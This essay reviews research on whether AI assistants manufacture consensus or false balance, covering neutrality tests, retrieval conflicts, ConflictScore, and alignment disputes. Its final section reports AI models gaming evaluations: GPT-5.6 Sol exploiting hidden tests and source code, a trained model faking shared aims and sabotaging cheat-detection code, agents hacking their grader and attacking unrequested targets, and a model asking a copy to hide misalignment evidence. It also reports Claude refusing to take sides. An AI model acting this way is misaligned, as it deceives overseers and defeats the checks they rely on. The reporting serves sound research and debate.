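| Type of question | GPT-4o neutral when offered "debatable" | GPT-4o neutral without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tastes | 97% | 89% |
| Political and social controversies | 94% | 78% |
| Questions with conflicting evidence online | 85% | 31% |
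| Unsolved problems | 80% | 31% |

GPT-4o took a side on about 69% of the unsolved problems when nothing in the prompt suggested that they were open. It was far more cautious about whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Perhaps its developers trained it to avoid giving opinions on politics and taste and gave less attention to open questions of fact. Of these experiments, the test on unsolved problems comes closest to measuring manufactured consensus, because the model is answering questions that nobody has settled.

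The 69% could be too high. GPT-4o sorted the answers into sides, and it might have counted "there is no evidence of parallel universes" as a "no". Also, not every question in the collection should get a neutral answer. One question in the conflicting-evidence group asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether such questions are open. All five models are also well behind those in use in 2026.

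### When models have to choose

Models don't always take the same side. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected 107 American controversies from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, and made models choose one of two positions on each. They used six neutral wordings, 15 times each, for 90 responses per issue. Five models answered the full set.

On 26 issues, the models' proportions of "pro" answers were within ten percentage points of one another. On 21 of these, nearly every response from every model took the same side. The issues included school book bans, employers' vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport. All the models also said every time that AI benefits society. On 12 other issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 points. For example, Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed school uniforms, unlike the rest.

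In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the model's responses took the same side. A user could ask one assistant such a question many times without learning that people disagree about it. On some issues, a second assistant would take the opposite side just as consistently, so asking both would at least reveal the dispute.

Some of the agreement between models may come from a tendency to say yes. The "pro" position won on 58% to 79% of the issues, depending on the model. Two models with this tendency will often agree even if they have learned nothing in common about the subject.

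Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose, including 83.3% of the time on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. Refusing avoids presenting a question as settled, but the user doesn't learn what the positions are. The refusals disappeared once the prompt included arguments from outside sources.

Models disagreed strongly about school uniforms in one study but wrote similar essays about cleanliness in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models, questions and tasks. Five models could all write that a policy has benefits but needs limits, then disagree when they have to answer yes or no.

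### The Washington Post's test

People often want a quick answer, which leaves less room for other views. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test of six models on political questions that researchers had designed. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper asked for 30-word answers, and a reporter judged whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

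| Model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The percentages are based on few questions. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’*, reports 20 questions, but GPT-5.5's one right-leaning answer was 3% of its total, which implies about 30. He adds that the *Post* asked each question five times to check that the answers were consistent.

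Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, though Mediaite calls it one of the two most balanced models and its one-sided answers lean left and right in similar numbers. A user who asks Grok a single question is more likely to get a one-sided answer than one who asks Claude, even though Claude's one-sided answers all lean left. Comparing the number of left and right answers measures a model's overall slant, which matters for fairness between parties. The column headed "Both" shows how often readers hear about the dispute.

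GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The question depends heavily on values, so a reader of either answer would have missed one side of a real dispute. However, The Decoder also notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus. On those topics, a model that always gave both sides could produce false balance.

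### Why models converge

Researchers have suggested several causes, but none of these studies isolates any of them. The most basic is pretraining. Models that learn from similar text should learn which argument is most common. This fits the finding that they were much better at recovering arguments that several writers had made.

This explains why models might share a favourite argument, but not why they would keep repeating it. If one essay in ten called for higher park fees, a model that had learned the proportions perfectly would call for them about one time in ten. The firm stances that Triedman and Shmatikov found on divisive issues suggest that later training narrows the range further.

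Automatic evaluators could cause some of this narrowing. *Argument Collapse* tested six, including reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer and can supply the scores used in training. It compared essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the debate with essays whose main argument was unique. All six tended to favour the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates for human essays and 62% to 72% for the models' essays. The result for human essays suggests that the evaluators weren't just rewarding a model's writing style.

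An argument may also be common because it is good, and an evaluator designed to score the quality of arguments favoured the shared ones too. The comparison shows that training with such evaluators would probably favour familiar arguments, but not that developers trained these five models that way. The judges in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* suggest a related problem. A judge that almost never declares a tie would reward one side of an open question, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to take that side.

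Length limits probably matter less. Both people and models made more distinctive arguments in the longer *Boston Review* essays, but the gap between them hardly changed (about 60 percentage points, versus 62 in the *Times* debates). Even 30 words leave room for two sides, as this 24-word example shows: "Supporters say the death penalty delivers justice and deters murder. Opponents say it risks executing innocent people and costs too much. Americans remain divided." A tight limit may still encourage a model to drop the second side, and the *Post* reported no comparison with longer answers.

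The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers, but gives no evidence for this. Triedman and Shmatikov offer some indirect support. When they gave models arguments to read, models from the same family tended to respond to the same ones, with a typical correlation of 0.72, against 0.51 for models from different families. Models in a family presumably share more training data, but they also share training methods, and either could explain the higher correlation.

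Memorising the original debates isn't the main cause of the overlap between models' arguments. *Argument Collapse* checked six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 onwards, some or all of which were published after three of the models' training data ended. In these forums, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The models could still have learned the same stock arguments from other writing on the same subjects.

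Developers can change how many sides a model presents. Google told the *Post* that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses, and Gemini gave both sides far more often than GPT-5.5, even though the two companies probably train on much of the same public text. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the five models that recommended moderation in the cleanliness debate. A developer can train a model to add a second side without widening the range of arguments it draws on, so readers may still see only the two most familiar arguments.

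## What do assistants report when their sources disagree?

Retrieval could stop an assistant from repeating the most common argument by giving the model a dissenting paper. But the dissent can still be lost when the software searches for documents, when the model selects which ones to rely on, or when it summarises them. Researchers have begun to score how well an answer reflects conflicts among its sources, but the most detailed of these scores counts documents without weighing their quality.

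### From the search to the summary

Suppose there are 20 equally good studies of a new reading programme for schools. Twelve found that it helped and eight found no benefit, so the question is still in dispute. A teacher asks a retrieval assistant about the programme's benefits.

The assistant turns her request into a search query. If the query includes the word "benefits", it will tend to match studies that found some. The software ranks the results, often by how closely they match the query, and passes the top few to the model. The top ten might include nine of the 12 positive studies and only one of the other eight. The model reads those ten, or perhaps just their abstracts, and may give the exception half a sentence or leave it out. The teacher will probably conclude that the programme works.

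On a settled question, the same steps can produce false balance. If a hundred good studies have found that a herb doesn't cure a disease and five poor ones have found that it does, a search for evidence on both sides could return five of each. The model may then give each group a paragraph.

The wording of a request affects the answer. In *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, a writer at McGill University's Office for Science and Society tested Consensus, a search tool that summarises academic papers. Consensus gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a therapy that applies suction cups to the skin, but reported a lack of good evidence when asked for the "scientific consensus". It used different papers for the two answers.

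Even the same question could get different answers. The writer asked three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is during pregnancy. In two answers, the finding of no increased risk of low birth weight came from "some studies", and in the other it came from "large studies and systematic reviews". A pregnant woman could learn only from the second phrase that the reassurance rests on strong evidence.

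Sometimes the sources an assistant searches don't include the dissent. McGill OSS notes that much of the criticism of pseudoscience appears on blogs, on podcasts and in magazines, so a tool that searches only academic papers can't find it. One such tool, Consensus, reported that ear acupuncture has "some health benefits". If only believers in a therapy publish papers on it, even a perfect search of the journals will return only their side.

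### What makes a document convincing to a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models handle conflicting documents on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two paragraphs from real web pages, one for each answer, and recorded which one it followed. They repeated this with many pairs to work out how often the model followed each paragraph.

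Editing the paragraphs to add scientific references or make the tone more objective had little effect or made them less convincing. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the user's question made a paragraph win considerably more often, although the line contained no evidence.

Wan and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and other models of that period, all long since superseded. They told the models to use only the text they were given, whereas an ordinary assistant can also draw on what it learned about aspartame in training.

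Newer models can still give far too much weight to a page that answers the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, assistants that run many searches before they answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from either of two sets of business records. The researchers then added one false document, a short trade review that named the wrong company, and reran the task.

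GPT-5.4's accuracy across the tasks fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 fell from above 80% to 1%. The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4's searches returned at least one of them every time. But it searched an average of 4.5 times per task, down from 7.1, and usually gave the false answer. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly.

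The apparent source of the false claim made some difference to how often GPT-5.4 followed it over the records. When the claim appeared in a trade review, the model switched to the false answer on 84% of the tasks it had previously got right. The figure was 83% for an official audit report and 54% for a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

These failures are errors rather than false balance, and the tasks differ from most scientific questions because only the false document stated an answer outright. A search for vaccines and autism, by contrast, returns many pages that state the accepted answer. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that gave the correct answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. A single bad source is therefore probably most dangerous on obscure questions, where nobody has clearly summarized the evidence.

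### Summaries that go beyond the paper

A model can also find the right paper, believe it, and still describe it wrongly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, which the reading programme can illustrate:

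| Conclusion in the study | Broader version in a summary |
|---|---|
| 60% of the pupils read better | Pupils read better with the programme |
| The programme improved reading | The programme improves reading |
| Pupils in the programme improved | Schools should adopt the programme |

A summary can broaden a paper's conclusion by dropping the number, turning a past result into a general truth, or turning a finding into advice. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so least. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for models than for experts who summarise articles for a medical journal's readers.

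Asking for accuracy didn't help. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the prompt only asked for a summary, and in 80 when it also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text, not factual errors, and a conclusion broader than the text's is sometimes justified. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the rates don't cover later models.

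Broadening can create a disagreement or conceal one. Suppose the reading programme helped seven-year-olds in one study and did nothing for eleven-year-olds in another. Those results are compatible, but if a model shortens them to "the programme works" and "the programme doesn't work", the reader sees a dispute between researchers who may not disagree. If the model retrieves only the first study and shortens its result in the same way, a finding about seven-year-olds looks like the answer for all children.

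In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for a related fault by asking them whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers that had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept those papers out of the search. The correct answer was therefore that the question was open, meaning that nobody had studied it rather than that researchers disagreed about it.

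Asked whether a model can predict from a handful of someone's past decisions what personal information they will share, GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a study that had examined other privacy settings with a much longer history for each user. In 43 claims about cited papers, the six models implied that the paper answered the question or came within one element of doing so. Of these claims, 34 were wrong according to an independent grading. When the models later checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34.

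When limited to yes or no, Astra answered that 98% of the questions were unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of the rest, it called the question open but described earlier work as having already done most of the work needed to answer it. The models apparently had the right information but gave a misleading account of it. However, Zyskind relied on AI graders, and most of the questions concerned machine learning.

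Changing the documents doesn't always change the answer, because a model's training data may include a paper that the search left out. In a related experiment, Zyskind removed the most relevant paper from the list. Of the answers that still mentioned the missing paper, 81% were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

### How ConflictScore works

A common way to check an assistant's facts is to pool its sources and accept any claim that at least one of them supports. An answer can get a perfect score this way even if half of its sources contradict it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that assesses each source separately. A model splits the answer into minimal factual claims, then labels whether each source supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The measure turns these labels into two scores, and lower is better for both.

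ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one other contradicts. ConflictScore-Ratio also takes account of how many documents are on each side:

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{c_1}{s_1+c_1} + \frac{c_2}{s_2+c_2} + \dots + \frac{c_n}{s_n+c_n}\right)$$

The answer contains *n* claims. For each claim *i*, *s*ᵢ documents support it and *c*ᵢ contradict it. Irrelevant documents don't count.

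| Documents on one claim | Conflicted? | Ratio for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 support, 1 contradicts | Yes | 0.1 |
| 5 support, 5 contradict | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0 support, 10 contradict | No | 1.0 |

An answer made up of the first two claims would have a count score of 1, since both are conflicted, and a ratio of 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. The count score is the same whether one document dissents or the documents split evenly, but the ratio differs. Using both measures also helps with claims that every document contradicts, like the one in the last row. Such a claim isn't conflicted, so it doesn't worsen the count score, but it gets the worst possible ratio.

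A model can lower its scores by qualifying its claims. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it answered yes without mentioning exceptions. In their illustration, two documents support that claim and two contradict it, for a ratio of 0.5. A better answer recommends vaccination but adds that some people, such as those with severe allergies, may be exceptions. Liu and colleagues count a document that supports only part of a claim as supporting it, so all four documents support the second answer and the ratio falls to 0.

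Gemini 3.5 Flash's labels seem fairly reliable. The model correctly identified whether a claim was conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels in the test data.

### What prompts for balance changed

Liu and colleagues took 100 contentious questions from Wan and colleagues' collection. They gave three models the conflicting passages for each question and asked for a three-paragraph report on its subject. One prompt did not mention disagreement. A second told the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. The strongest prompt gave detailed rules: hedge when the evidence is uncertain, avoid definite claims unless the sources agree, attribute information, and point out conflicts explicitly.

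| Model | Score | No mention of balance | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Count | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| | Ratio | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Count | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| | Ratio | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | Count | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |
| | Ratio | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.185 |

About half of all claims were conflicted under every prompt. The brief instruction lowered that share by less than two percentage points for each model. With only 100 reports per setting, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-32B did worse under the detailed rules than with no mention of balance.

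Liu and colleagues suggest that the way ConflictScore splits a report into claims may explain Qwen's result. A model that follows the rules closely might write that one source found better reading scores and another found no change. That sentence is balanced, but ConflictScore splits it into a claim for the programme and a claim against it, and some documents will contradict each one. A report can therefore score worse because it attributes the disagreement more carefully. If this happened often, the high counts are weak evidence that models ignore conflicts in their sources.

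Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better than general advice. In another experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using ten search results, then tried again after receiving ConflictScore's findings about their first answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% with these findings, while prompting it only to pay attention to the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8%. Where ConflictScore had detected a conflict, the model corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

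One of the spoiled answers was about chewing gum in Singapore. The accepted answer was that only importing and selling gum is illegal. The model originally got this right, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages listed chewing it as illegal too.

### How one bad document can reward hedging

ConflictScore gives all documents equal weight, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a review of a hundred trials. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which led to the Singapore error.

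This can turn a test for manufactured consensus into one that rewards false balance. Suppose that an assistant retrieves ten documents about vaccines and autism. Nine report that vaccines don't cause autism, and the tenth is a website that claims they do. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

| Answer | Documents for and against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines do not cause autism. | 9 to 1 | 0.1 |
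| Some sources report a link and others do not. | 10 to 0 | 0 |
| Large studies have found no link, though one website claims there is one. | 10 to 0 | 0 |

The plain answer is correct but gets the worst ratio. It also counts as conflicted, so its count score is 1, while the other two score 0. The second answer is false balance, but it gets a perfect score because each document supports part of it. A careful labeller might decide that the nine good documents contradict the second answer because it makes the question look open, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

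The third answer also scores perfectly, so ConflictScore doesn't require false balance, but it doesn't distinguish an accurate weight-of-evidence statement from a misleading one. Training a model on these scores would encourage it to hedge whenever its search returned a single dissenting page, however poor. The rule against definite claims unless the sources agree has the same effect, since one dissenting website breaks the agreement.

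The score can also miss manufactured consensus that comes from the search. In the reading example, the claim that the programme works has a ratio of 0.1 across the ten studies the assistant retrieved, but it would have a ratio of 0.4 across all 20, because 8 of them contradict it. If the search had returned only ten positive studies, the claim would have scored a perfect 0, even though the full set of studies is split 12 to 8.

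Weighting documents by quality is the obvious remedy, but it requires a way to judge quality. Liu and colleagues asked a model to rate how trustworthy each document was before it reconsidered its answers, and accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. A test for both false balance and manufactured consensus would need a better estimate of what the evidence supports than a count of search results.

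### Counting studies as votes

The search tool Consensus makes the same mistake in a form that users can see. For some questions, it displays a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, showing how many papers answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". When McGill OSS asked whether ivermectin, a drug for parasites, can treat cancer, the bar leaned towards yes, although the text beside it said there was not enough evidence in humans.

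Both could be accurate, because a paper about mice can count as a yes. But someone who asks this question probably wants to know about people, and may only glance at the bar. The McGill writer found similarly skewed bars for fentanyl absorbed through the skin and for essential oils as a memory aid. He compares the meter to Rotten Tomatoes, which scores films by the share of favourable reviews and counts a novice's review as much as an experienced critic's.

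Counting the studies on each side can mislead even if every study is honest and competent. Suppose a treatment works, but each of ten studies is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the effect. On average, six of the ten will miss it. The count would be 6 to 4 against the treatment, although the same data combined into one analysis might clearly show a benefit.

Counting studies can also mislead in the opposite direction. If 200 teams test a useless treatment and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck, about ten will find one. If only those ten publish, the count will be 10 to 0 in the treatment's favour. Experts who combine studies know to look for this problem, called publication bias. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that language models may not detect or adjust for it when they summarise several studies.

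Meters and counts are appealing partly because they look objective. But a written answer can include details they leave out, such as the fact that the positive studies were in mice. In Consensus's answer on ivermectin, the text was better than the graph above it.

### One-sided research reports

A research agent that runs dozens of searches has more chances to find opposing views. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents report them. It used 168 debate questions from ProCon and labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the view the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it was written with the highest level of confidence.

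| System, as of August 2025 | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Even long answers often gave only one side. GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged about 142 statements each across all the questions in the study, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions didn't include a single opposing statement. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the questions and was nearly always very confident. Its deep-research mode was far less confident but still usually gave only one side. A cautious tone helps readers somewhat, but they still don't learn what the opposing argument is.

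The wording of the questions explains part of this. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites a list of reasons. GPT-5's deep research also gave one-sided answers when the researchers framed the same debate the opposite way, so two people with opposite assumptions could each get a long, well-referenced report supporting their view. The rates might be lower for people who ask neutrally.

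Like ConflictScore, this test ignores the strength of the evidence. An answer would pass with 100 statements for one position and one against, even on a question that divides experts evenly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues applied the test only to debate questions, and on questions of established fact it would reward false balance.

Newer tests of research agents also examine how they handle disagreement. *AgentDisCo* (2026) compares several commercial agents partly on balance, which a language model scores. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) includes questions that require an agent to identify conflicts between sources. Where independent public sources exist, its reference answers record whether they agree or diverge, or whether there is only one. The last label is useful because a reader could easily mistake the lack of disagreement in a single-source answer for consensus.

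## What do alignment researchers disagree about, and how can one tell?

To check an assistant's account of a research field, a reader needs to know which of the field's questions are open. Hardly any alignment researchers now doubt that AI models sometimes exploit flaws in how people score them. Researchers still disagree about whether AI's help with AI research will lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Recent data contradict the claim that measured progress in AI has stalled since 2024.

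### Models exploit flaws in how they are scored

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

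The cheating also spoiled METR's measurement of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
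| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The rate at which models cheat is also uncertain, because METR can count only the attempts it detects and thinks the wording of the instructions affects the rate.

But there is little dispute left over whether models cheat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged cheating by the model in its system card, the technical document it published with the model. OpenAI would presumably rather sell a model that doesn't cheat, so its agreement with an outside evaluator is good evidence.

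### What the cheating implies

Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour foreshadows AI systems that pursue their own goals against their developers. Those who think it does argue that, because a model gets the same reward whether it does the task or finds another way to score well, training may strengthen a general tendency to seek the score by any available means. A much more capable model with that tendency could recognise its developers as an obstacle, since they can fix the flaw or shut the model down, and might then act against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a broader version of this worry in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that current training methods can't reliably give a model the goals its developers intend.

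Sceptics think cheating can be explained without assuming that the model has lasting goals. The model may exploit a bug only because similar exploits worked in training, and have no goal once the task is over. If so, cheating is an engineering fault that better tests and clearer instructions should reduce.

In a 2025 experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat also behaves worse in other ways. They described ways to cheat on coding tasks to a model, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. For instance, it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on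 cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Both sides can use this result, because it shows that cheating can spread into something worse and that changing the instructions can largely prevent this, at least in a model that had help finding the tricks.

People also disagree about an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers it a case of serious misalignment, noting that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that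 a person at OpenAI launched the agents, and that a physical firewall or ordinary guardrails would have stopped them.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Marcus argues that people can still control AI if they take basic precautions, which doesn't contradict Amodei's description of what the agents did without them. They disagree about whether such precautions would work against a much more capable system.

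METR takes another view and finds the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch a model cheating, it could probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

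This makes the dispute hard to settle by counting how often models are caught cheating. If next year's models rarely are, their developers may have fixed the problem, or the models may have become better at evading detection. METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

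AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Neither side denies that this helps, but they disagree about how strong the effect will become. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training.

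Their basic model has a loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. However, the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each new one may take more work. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to the same level takes half as much computing power. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* is the models' capability. Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, and the product measures how past improvements affect the rate of improvement by making models more capable.

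Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. If the sum is 0.8, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 13%. If the sum is 1.2, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of about 2.3, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining now, but that the loop is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. Two of them,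 in a 2026 note for METR, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9). Naam and Cunningham's group may measure strength differently, so the comparison is rough. Both would answer "no" if asked whether AI progress is self-sustaining today, but that shared answer hides a large disagreement about how close it is.

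Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, but he calculates from benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol should do so on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the benchmark and research tasks differ, but thinks a sixteenfold gap is too large for that to explain. Research that takes a person months would require a model to complete a great many such tasks in a row without failing.

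But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement and says it is starting to happen across the industry.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the term "recursive self-improvement." According to METR's note, some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its successors, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. Amodei can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun, and Cunningham and colleagues can say that self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't, without contradicting each other. An assistant that quoted the two side by side could easily make them seem to disagree about the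 present and miss the real dispute, which is about the future.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published new evidence from 11 weeks inside Anthropic, where it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

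According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the period, so METR could not observe what would happen with the other inputs held fixed.

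People drew very different conclusions from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a reply of sorts published the same month, argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show models falling further behind the forecasts.

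Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two other positions. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would weaken the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years, and he expects a similar jump in AI research.

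Many of these people's views depend in large part on whether some bottleneck will hold progress back. AI might do most of a researcher's work but still depend on people to judge which ideas to pursue, or on experiments that need scarce computing power. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment. According to TheZvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that might change their minds most.

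### Measured progress has not stalled

Public data are enough to reject the claim that measured capabilities have stalled since 2024. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that the length of task a model can complete roughly doubles with every five points. By that rule, the 25 points between o1 and Astra amount to five doublings, or about a thirtyfold increase in task length.

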